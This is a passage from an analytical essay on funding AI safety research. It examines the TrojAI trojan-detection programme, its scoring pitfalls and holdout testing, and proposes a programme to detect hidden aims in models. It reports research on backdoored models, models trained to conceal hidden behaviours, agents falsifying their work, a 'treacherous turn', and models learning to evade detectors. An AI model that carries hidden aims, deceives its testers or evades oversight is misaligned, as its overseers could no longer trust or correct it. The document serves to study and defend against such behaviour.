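In a typical round, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the first set with the answers so that research teams could develop detectors, which are programs that estimate the probability that a model contains a trojan. A team then sent its detector to NIST, which ran it on a second set that the team had never seen. The detector ran without an internet connection or human help. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard, and the team could try again about 12 hours later.

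A team that repeatedly tests its detector on the same hidden models, keeping every change that raises its score and dropping every change that lowers it, will gradually fit the detector to those particular models. NIST therefore kept a third set, the holdout set, to check whether this had happened.

The call also set a numerical goal for each stage. If a detector gives a model a probability p of having a trojan, its log score for that model is

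−ln p if the model has a trojan, or −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. A detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.693, and a perfect one scores 0. The goal was 0.347, halfway between the two, which a detector could reach by giving the right answer a probability of 71% every time. In the first full round, which used image classifiers, several teams met the success criterion on the holdout set, according to TrojAI (2020).

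TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) explains that the testers moved straight on from the second round because of the teams' progress and worries about false alarms. Some doctored images can fool a clean model in much the same way that a trigger sets off a trojan, so for the third round the testers trained the models to resist such images. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds between June 2020 and December 2024, not counting a preliminary one. They covered images, text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally language models. TrojAI's testers could keep the same task, detecting whether a model contained a trojan, and change only the models, whereas Safeguarded AI gave up part of its original aim when AI advanced.

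### Why the programme changed its score

The log score turned out to reward teams for how they set their probabilities, which IARPA didn't much care about. Suppose a detector gives every model with a trojan a probability of 60% and every clean model a probability of 40%. It separates the two groups perfectly, yet its log score is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, which misses the goal. The log score also penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the detector gives 0.1% to a model that has a trojan, its score for that model is 6.9, ten times worse than a 50% guess. Reese and colleagues say the teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and quickly learned to avoid values close to 0 or 1.

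The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen model with a trojan than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, so the detector in the example would now score 1.

This was a sensible change for comparing detectors, but ROC-AUC leaves out two things that a user needs to know. Someone with a single model to check has nothing to rank it against, and has to choose a probability above which to reject it. The number of false alarms also depends on how common trojans are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If half of all models have trojans, as in TrojAI, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 2% have them, the share of correct alarms is

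(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

The detector's ROC-AUC is the same in both cases. The 2019 call had suggested a 2% rate for some later stages, which would have been closer to real use.

### What the hidden tests caught

In the image round of February 2021, a group from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The detectors had overfitted, learning the peculiarities of the published models instead of general signs of a trojan. The group's next detector met the goal, doing better on the hidden models but worse on the published ones. Testing on the published models alone would have made this improvement look like a decline.

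The testers found no sign that repeated attempts had revealed the hidden test set. In the three groups of submissions they examined closely, scores were not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set.

The testers also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, because hidden data from the same round could not show whether a detector would work on anything else. A detector from Arm and the University of California San Diego did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. The third-round models differed from the second-round ones only in having been trained against doctored images. The Perspecta group did better, with some of its fourth-round detectors also working well on second-round models and tolerably on third-round ones.

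A later analysis found that many detectors worked on unfamiliar model designs but were extremely sensitive to details such as how long the testers had trained a model and how accurate it was. Moving from images to text took the teams a lot of new work. NIST's *Results* warns that a leaderboard score measures a detector's performance only on the dataset used, not its general quality.

Two detection methods did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and suits small models, but the signs of a trojan become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as the models grew.

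The testers also combined detectors, and combinations from several teams beat those from a single team, though less consistently on the holdout sets. This is some evidence for paying several teams to try different methods in parallel. Opening the competition to everyone achieved less. NIST's *Spotlight* (2023) invited anyone to take part, but the programme attracted fewer outside researchers than its managers had hoped.

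### Perfect scores on language models

Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, giving TrojAI the open-weight models it needed, and the first language-model round followed in April 2024. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes the test set as 12 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, half of them with trojans. Four teams produced detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a detector that ranked the 12 models at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score. But six trojans are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. By the same calculation that applies to a clean safety test, finding all six is compatible with missing up to 39% of similar trojans. The image round of February 2021 had 288 hidden test models and another 288 in its holdout set. The language-model round had no holdout set, so the testers lost their usual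 check on repeated attempts. Large models are expensive to build and store. The 24 models listed for this round in the final report take up more than twice as much space as the 1,200 from the first image round.

The testers then tried the four detectors on 12 language models with less reliable trojans. The official round included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and none of the triggers in these 12 did. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

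The official test sets were easier than they looked because the testers had filtered out many of the harder cases, including models with unreliable trojans. An unreliable trojan can still be dangerous. A trigger that works only 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of working at least once in ten attempts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes a collection of 28,235 leftover models, more than the programme used. Some were spare, while others had failed the requirements for accuracy or for the reliability of their trojans. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a diagnostic on patients who are obviously ill and volunteers who are obviously healthy.

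Detectors don't always fail on unreliable trojans. In a 2023 question-answering round, the testers ran every team's submissions on models whose triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while the official round required more than 0.75. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. These models were smaller than Llama 2, and the testers don't establish why the language-model detectors did so much worse. With only 12 models, chance may explain part of the difference.

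TrojAI did not test any detector on a frontier model. Its largest model had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2. Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps, and they describe today's largest language models as an unsolved security problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 planted trojans and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But the largest model in the scanner's tests had 14 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

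### A misleading score for repairs

In its last year TrojAI also tested methods for removing trojans without discarding the model. The testers needed a measure that would penalise a method for leaving the trojan in place and also for damaging the model. They multiplied two fractions and called the result fidelity:

fidelity = [(A₀ − A₁) ÷ A₀] × (Q₁ ÷ Q₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and Q₀ and Q₁ are the model's scores on a general knowledge test. A method that halves the trigger's success rate and lowers the model's test score by a tenth gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A clean model has no trojan to remove, so the first fraction counts as 1.

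That last rule makes the leaderboard for language models hard to read. Judging by its averages, 12 of the 21 hidden models had trojans and nine were clean. A program that returned every model unchanged would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each of the others, for an average of 9 ÷ 21, or 0.43. In a snapshot of the leaderboard from around the end of 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time in the models it had repaired. Most of its score came from the clean models. A director who took 0.52 to mean that the problem was half solved would be badly mistaken, and could avoid the error by listing the score for doing nothing beside the others.

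### Planted faults and faults that arise by themselves

Testers who plant a fault know the right answer, which nobody does in most AI safety research. TrojAI's testers could count how many trojans a detector found, much as the M72 investigators can count cases of tuberculosis, and a team could not dispute the result by questioning what a trojan was. TrojAI could therefore set a goal, see within months whether anyone had reached it, and move on. A director could do the same with other faults, for example by training some models to lie about a certain subject and asking teams to identify them.

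But the testers knew only about the faults they had planted. A model can also develop faults when its training data contain a misleading pattern. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, for example, the model may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, and an attacker might be able to exploit them in the same way as planted ones. When a detector flagged a model with no planted trojan, the leaderboard counted a false alarm, though the detector may sometimes have found a real fault that the testers didn't know about. The programme tried to make these faults rarer and to filter them out, which was reasonable for an agency worried about sabotage. A donor worried about unintended faults, though, may find them more interesting than the planted ones.

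Planted trojans are thus a surrogate endpoint for that donor. Human challenge trials in medicine are a close parallel. Researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, so they know who has been exposed and get an answer within weeks. In the 1990s, the oral cholera vaccine CVD 103-HgR protected most American volunteers in such trials. When researchers then gave it or a placebo to about 67,000 people in Jakarta, where cholera occurs naturally, its estimated efficacy was only 14%. The challenge trials were a poor guide to how well the vaccine would work in Jakarta. They had still measured real protection, and American regulators later approved a version of the vaccine for travellers, whose circumstances are more like the volunteers'.

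Success on planted trojans doesn't reliably carry over even to trojans planted in a different way. Using 40 of the language models built for the 2024 round, the testers trained simple monitors to detect an active trojan from a model's activations. These monitors used the same kind of formula that can show whether a model recognises a test. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.998 for trojans of one design and 0.865 for those of another. The testers had to know each trigger to train its monitor, so this method could not have found an unknown one.

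Research since the programme ended has met the same difficulty. A detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases in two small models, but in none of 16 cases that used a different planting method. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an assumption behind Microsoft's scanner, that a model with a trojan will sometimes reveal it in freely generated text. The paper used a model whose hidden behaviour, an obsession with Harry Potter, responded to a subject instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the obsession.

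The fault that many donors fear most is also the hardest to obtain naturally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system hiding its aims until people can no longer stop it. TrojAI's testers tried to make this behaviour emerge in simple game-playing agents by rewarding them for turning against an observer. It never developed by itself, though the testers could easily train it in on purpose. Its failure to emerge is mildly reassuring, but such small agents provide little evidence about frontier models. A programme on treacherous turns would therefore have had to rely on planted examples.

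Planted faults, like staged safety tests, are still useful for rejecting methods. To gain confidence in a detector that passes, researchers would need to try it on faults that arose in ordinary training and that someone had already found by other means. AI companies are most likely to have such examples, in saved versions of models whose misbehaviour they discovered late. A few dozen of these, kept hidden from the research teams, would test whether a detector can find faults that nobody planted, which TrojAI's 19,264 models could not test.

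## Programme practices that carry over, and how they must change

A funder can copy some parts of a directed programme and leave out others. TrojAI, for example, kept hidden tests and made its second year of funding depend on results, but asked its teams to share code instead of competing. Most of Wellcome Leap's practices can also be used in AI safety, though nearly all need changes.

### The director and the teams

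A health programme gives its director a short term and control of the budget so that money can move quickly from a failing project to a promising one. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), its directors usually serve three years and can stay for two more. ARIA says the time limit forces them to cut projects that aren't working. AI safety needs this power at least as much as medicine does, because the AI models change as well as the results. ARIA could cancel Safeguarded AI's £18 million award on a call with its chief executive, without consulting a committee.

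Suitable directors are harder to find in AI safety. Wellcome Leap looks for people who are typically five to ten years past their last degree and have already done something important, such as starting a company or running a research centre. Medicine has plenty of such people. In AI safety, many people with that much experience work for a few AI companies, and a director on a three-year term will soon need another job. A director who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a conflict of interest when one of OpenAI's models fails the programme's tests.

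Funders should keep the role of programme director, but ask directors to declare any job talks with a company and hand over decisions about it. They should also appoint a deputy at the start. Nora Ammann could take over Safeguarded AI halfway through because she had helped to shape it from the beginning. Directors shouldn't be able to change the programme's purpose without asking the funder.

Health programmes fund several teams because nobody knows in advance which method will work. Wellcome Leap's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sets no number of awards in advance. If five methods each have a 20% chance of working, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is

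1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

AI safety methods often depend on the same assumption, which makes extra teams less useful. Suppose all five teams look for hidden aims in a model's activations, and there is a 50% chance that the activations contain no readable trace of such aims. If there is a trace, each team has a 40% chance of finding a way to read it. Each team still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

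0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%

Ten such teams would raise this only to just under 50%. The director would do better to replace one of the five with a team that studies training data or questions the model. Medicine has this problem too, but AI safety teams are also likely to rely on the same few models and test sets. Parallel teams are worth keeping if the director chooses teams with different assumptions. A smaller, more varied group also gives an AI company fewer outsiders to approve.

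### Stages and contracts

Stop decisions help the teams as well as the director, because without a planned date the end of a grant can surprise them. 80,000 Hours heard several stories from grantmakers who thought they had warned a grantee about poor results, but the grantee was still shocked when the funding ended.

Fast AI progress is a reason for shorter stages. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reviews and about 2.8-fold between six-monthly ones. The director also needs to ask whether the programme would start this project today, a question that comes up less often in medicine. A team can meet every milestone for a method that AI companies have since built for themselves.

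Short stages make jobs less secure, and good researchers may not leave a permanent post for six months of funding. A funder could promise three months' pay to any team whose project it ends, at least when the reason is progress elsewhere rather than poor work. That would also make it easier for directors to stop projects they know have become pointless.

Schmidt Sciences uses stages differently in a 2026 pilot programme on detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models. It offers grants of $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, and describes its progress meetings as "not evaluative". If the pilot as a whole shows signs of meaningful progress, Schmidt Sciences may invest much more. This suits exploratory research, because a team can admit that a method is failing without risking its salaries. But the call for proposals describes no point at which a team with a three-year grant would have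 to justify its remaining funding, so a grant made in 2026 could still be paying for an outdated idea in 2029.

Contracts also cause delays. When Wellcome Leap set up its research network, it said a funding agreement could take as long as a year to finalise. Organisations that join the network therefore sign a standard agreement before they have a project, and more than 100 have joined. Once Wellcome Leap accepts a proposal from one of them, only the work plan and the cost are left to negotiate. It says work can often begin within days.

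The agreement gives Leap a good deal of control. Leap, but not the research organisation, can end a project for its own convenience, although Leap says it wouldn't normally do so. Leap can also review a paper for 30 days before publication and ask for up to 30 more days if a patent application is needed. If the organisation makes too little effort to bring its results into use, Leap can demand a plan and, six months later, take over that work.

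Most of this would work for university teams in AI safety. MIT, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge already belong to Leap's network, so their lawyers are familiar with such contracts. It would work less well for AI companies, because a company that lends its models to a programme may receive no money from it, and would then have little reason to sign a contract that only the funder can leave.

An AI safety funder therefore needs two contracts. The one with the research teams can stay close to Leap's. The other is an access agreement with the companies, and it has to come first. It could usefully include Leap's 60-day limit on publication delays, with the time used for security fixes instead of patents.

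### Saying in advance what would count

Health funders often write a target profile, a list of what a product must do to be worth using. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) published its preferences for a new tuberculosis vaccine for teenagers and adults, which included at least 50% efficacy against tuberculosis of the lungs, ten years of protection and no more than three doses. The candidate vaccine M72 could pass its trial with an observed efficacy of about 40%, which would still be below the WHO's preferred level. Developers can see that gap before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars because the WHO published its preferences first.

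AI safety has no body with the WHO's authority, and a fixed numerical target soon goes out of date. Schmidt Sciences' pilot partly solves this by asking for tools that use a model's internal workings and outperform methods that don't need access to them. The minimum rises as those other methods improve. A profile should also cover what an AI company would need, such as a limit on how much the method adds to the cost of running a model. The director can get those figures from the companies' engineers before any research starts.

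Registering a prediction protects a result from later reinterpretation. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. All 25 published later were registered, and only 2 of them found a benefit. Treatment had also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

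Preregistration is easier to abuse in AI research because experiments are quick. The M72 investigators had to register their trial years before anyone could know the result, but an AI team can run a test in an afternoon and register its "prediction" the next day. Teams should therefore predict the results of tests they can't run themselves, on hidden or unreleased models. For example, a team might record a 70% chance that its detector will pass the next hidden test. Failed predictions should stay public.

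Health funders also arrange for a product's use before they know whether it works. The Uzima stillbirth programme has invited health ministers to help shape it, and Wellcome Leap plans to help participating countries adopt the most effective tools after the first three years. Another funder can also be ready early to pay for the next stage. In 2022 researchers at Caltech reported that a new vaccine gave monkeys broad immune responses against relatives of the COVID-19 virus. Wellcome Leap (2022), which had paid for some of the work, announced at the same time that CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, was starting the first human trials.

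AI safety methods have only a few possible users, and no regulator or buyer expects those users to adopt a new one. A funder can still ask for a promise small enough that a company might accept it. For example, the company could agree to run a detector on one model for three months if the detector passes two hidden tests, and then to publish whether it kept using the detector and why. The programme could also plan for users who don't train frontier models, such as government testing institutes.

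The table uses "keep" for a practice that needs only small changes.

| Practice | What it does in health | What threatens it in AI safety | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term-limited director who controls the money | Moves funding quickly to what works | Few candidates, with close ties to AI companies | Keep, with a deputy and rules on conflicts of interest |
| Parallel teams | Protect against a wrong guess about methods | Teams that share assumptions and models fail together | Keep, but choose teams for their differences |
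| Stop decisions | End weak projects at planned points | Projects become unnecessary between reviews | Change to six-month stages with closing pay |
| Standard contracts | Save months of negotiation | AI companies aren't paid and can refuse | Keep for teams; add a separate access agreement |
| Target profile | States the minimum a product must do | Fixed numbers go out of date | Drop the fixed number; compare with the best alternative |
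| Registered predictions | Stop researchers from switching outcomes | Teams can run the test before they register | Change to predictions about hidden or future models |
| Planning for use | Prepares buyers and the next funder | Few users, who have no duty to adopt anything | Change to a small promise to try the method |

### Funding organisations and letting them choose

Coefficient Giving's largest grants of 2026 follow a different model. It finds people it trusts, gives their organisation a lot of money and lets them decide what to work on. Its biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch grant is more than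 double what Epoch received in the previous four years.

Some of these decisions were very quick. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute, which aims to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. Resolution waited six weeks from its first conversation to confirmation of its grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

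A directed programme can choose its teams almost as fast. Wellcome Leap allowed a total of 45 days to review abstracts and full proposals for *In Utero*, about as long as Resolution waited. But a director has to design the programme before anyone can apply, whereas Resolution's founders brought their own plan.

A standing organisation's bigger advantage is that it can change its work without renegotiating a contract. When OpenAI needed outside help after the Hugging Face break-in, Redwood's chief scientist could join the investigation. A team with a milestone due in six weeks might have had to decline. Organisations also keep their staff together after a project ends. Much of AI safety, such as finding out whether alignment is possible, is too open-ended for a numerical goal.

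Such an organisation is harder to hold to account. Resolution wants to develop alignment methods that deserve more confidence, or else find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either result would be useful, but an outsider will struggle to tell a well-founded negative result from slow progress. Its grant guarantees $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Those conditions limit waste, but they measure whether Resolution can spend the money rather than what it discovers.

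Ending funding is also more drastic. A programme director can close one of 13 teams and keep the rest going. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so withdrawing might close the whole organisation, and a funder will naturally put off that decision. A single second approver saves time but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake or a conflict of interest, such as the one behind the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

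Standing organisations are also more exposed to a fall in AI share prices. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' value. Chen asked people in the field how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent said that Claude had put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. After such a crash, a programme with all $50 million in the bank could finish its work, but an organisation that spends $35 million a year and relies on its funding being renewed might have to lay off most of its staff.

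The shortage of grantmakers still favours large grants. 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens more grantmakers even if annual giving only doubles from its 2026 level, and says several funders are worried about finding them. One decision about Resolution committed as much money as three Leap programmes. Spending $1 billion a year through Leap-sized programmes would require about 60 directors at once, which equals Hazell's upper estimate of the number of full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

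Coefficient Giving is short of both organisations to fund and people to investigate them. Its *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals and holds pitch days with other organisations. This should produce more good proposals, but grantmakers have to investigate each one, so it may worsen the shortage of grantmakers before it helps.

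Manifund relies on part-time grantmakers. Thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025, or about $150,000 each. At that rate it would take about 6,500 of them to distribute $1 billion, so they can't replace large funders, but they can find projects early. In 2023, four of them gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund estimates that its stake would now be worth $7.6 million if grants worked like start-up investments. That estimate is based on valuing Resolution at what Coefficient Giving paid, and Resolution has barely begun its work.

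Funders can use different models for different problems. Open-ended research probably suits organisations like Resolution, while a directed programme makes more sense for a problem with a pass-or-fail test. Coefficient Giving could also add a little accountability to its largest grants. Half of one percent of Resolution's grant, or $800,000, would pay for several outside reviews and a public record of what Resolution expected to achieve.

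### Illustration: a programme to find hidden aims

A hypothetical three-year, $50 million programme would start in January 2027 and try to detect hidden aims in AI models. A hidden aim is a goal that a model pursues while concealing it from the people who use or test it.

A health funder might write the goal as follows:

By December 2029, detect 90% of the hidden aims that testers have planted in DeepSeek V4.

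The goal is clear and has a deadline, but it sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that raised an alarm for every model would meet it. DeepSeek V4 would also be 44 months old by the deadline. At a four-month doubling time, the best models' time horizons would have grown about 2,000-fold since its release.

The 90% goal might also prove far too easy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes, small programs that read a model's activations, on two models that denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, but their transcripts had the same structure. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Not long before, another team had found probes ineffective in this setting. A director who set the goal based on that earlier result could have seen a team meet it before the first milestone.

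The probe had to judge a denial of a particular goal, which is easier than finding a goal that nobody has thought of. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

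That average combines very different results for the two methods of planting. The researchers trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on the rest. A team could therefore score much higher just by getting an easier set of models. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

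A better goal for the programme would be:

Every six months, the research teams must find the hidden aim in at least 80% of altered models while wrongly flagging no more than 2% of clean ones. An outside team builds all the test models from models released in the previous six months, and the research teams don't see the test models beforehand.

A target for detection rate must also state the allowed false alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe to look for AI agents that had falsified something during their work. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to allow 1%. A team using that probe would therefore meet a 50% detection target at the 2% setting and miss it at the 1% setting.

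The testers can turn the new goal into a pass mark. They might build 100 altered models each time, with 25 different aims planted in each of the four ways that Sheshadri and colleagues used. They would also need about 400 clean models, trained on something unusual but harmless, so that a detector can't succeed just by noticing that someone has altered the model. A detector would pass if it found the aim in at least 87 of the 100 altered models and flagged no more than three of the 400 clean ones.

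With these pass marks, a detector with a true detection rate of 80% has about a 5% chance of reaching 87 detections. One that actually raises false alarms 2% of the time has about a 4% chance of raising three or fewer in the test. A detector that finds 90% of hidden aims and raises false alarms 0.5% of the time passes both parts about 75% of the time. The testers should also require at least 18 successes out of 25 for each of the four planting methods. A detector that finds only half of the aims planted by one method would then have about a 2% chance of passing that part.

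These calculations assume the models are independent, but all of them would derive from a few originals, so the real marks would have to be somewhat stricter. Six rounds would need 3,000 models, less than a sixth of the number TrojAI's testers built, though each would be much larger.

The first test, in month 6, would check only that each team has a detector that works on unfamiliar models. Stop decisions in months 12, 18, 24 and 30 would use the full marks. If a single failure ended funding, a team with the good detector above would keep its funding through all four decisions only 32% of the time (0.75⁴). If two failures in a row were required, it would keep its funding 84% of the time. A detector with a true detection rate of 80% and the same low rate of false alarms would fail both of the first two full tests about 92% of the time. The two-failure rule would cost an extra six months of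 funding for most weak teams, which seems worth paying to avoid losing most of the good ones.

Seven teams with $4 million each would use $28 million. The outside testers might get $10 million, and $5 million could pay for computing. Another $4 million would pay for engineers who know the companies' systems to help the teams work with them, leaving $3 million for the director's office. The testers should report to the funder rather than to the director, who has an interest in declaring success.

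The access agreement would let the testers alter copies of recent models on the company's computers and let detectors read the activations there. It would name the people with access, limit publication delays to 60 days and bar the company from suppressing a result because it was unfavourable. If no company had signed by the planned launch date, the funder could postpone the programme or run it on open-weight models and state that the results apply only to those models.

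| Way the programme could fail | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| A detector flags every model | It meets the goal | It fails on the clean models |
| AI advances faster than expected | The target model becomes outdated | Each test uses recent models |
| Teams tune their methods to the test | They have one known model to work on | They never see the test models beforehand |
| A weak team continues for three years | The goal has no earlier deadline | Two failures in a row end its funding |
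| A company refuses access | The problem doesn't arise, because V4 is open-weight | The funder knows before launch |
| Real hidden aims differ from planted ones | The risk remains | The risk remains |
| AI companies ignore a good detector | The risk remains | The risk remains, unless one has promised a trial |

The programme's most serious remaining weakness is that it relies on planted aims. As with TrojAI's trojans, methods that work on planted aims may not work on faults that arise on their own. The programme would also miss a danger that no single model contains, such as a harmful plan that emerges when hundreds of agents work together.

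If a company trained a model to avoid a good detector's alarms, the model might learn to hide its aim better instead of losing it. The access agreement could forbid such training during the programme, but it couldn't bind the company's competitors. If hidden aims are rare, false alarms would also be a problem, as they are with trojan detectors. If one model in 50 has a hidden aim, only about 45% of the alarms from a detector that just meets the goal would be correct.

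A pass in December 2029 would also be weak evidence about the models of 2031, because the second version of the goal covers only recent models. Somebody would have to keep building new test models for as long as companies release new AI models, which is work for a permanent organisation. The funder should therefore choose the testers from an organisation it is willing to support after the director leaves.
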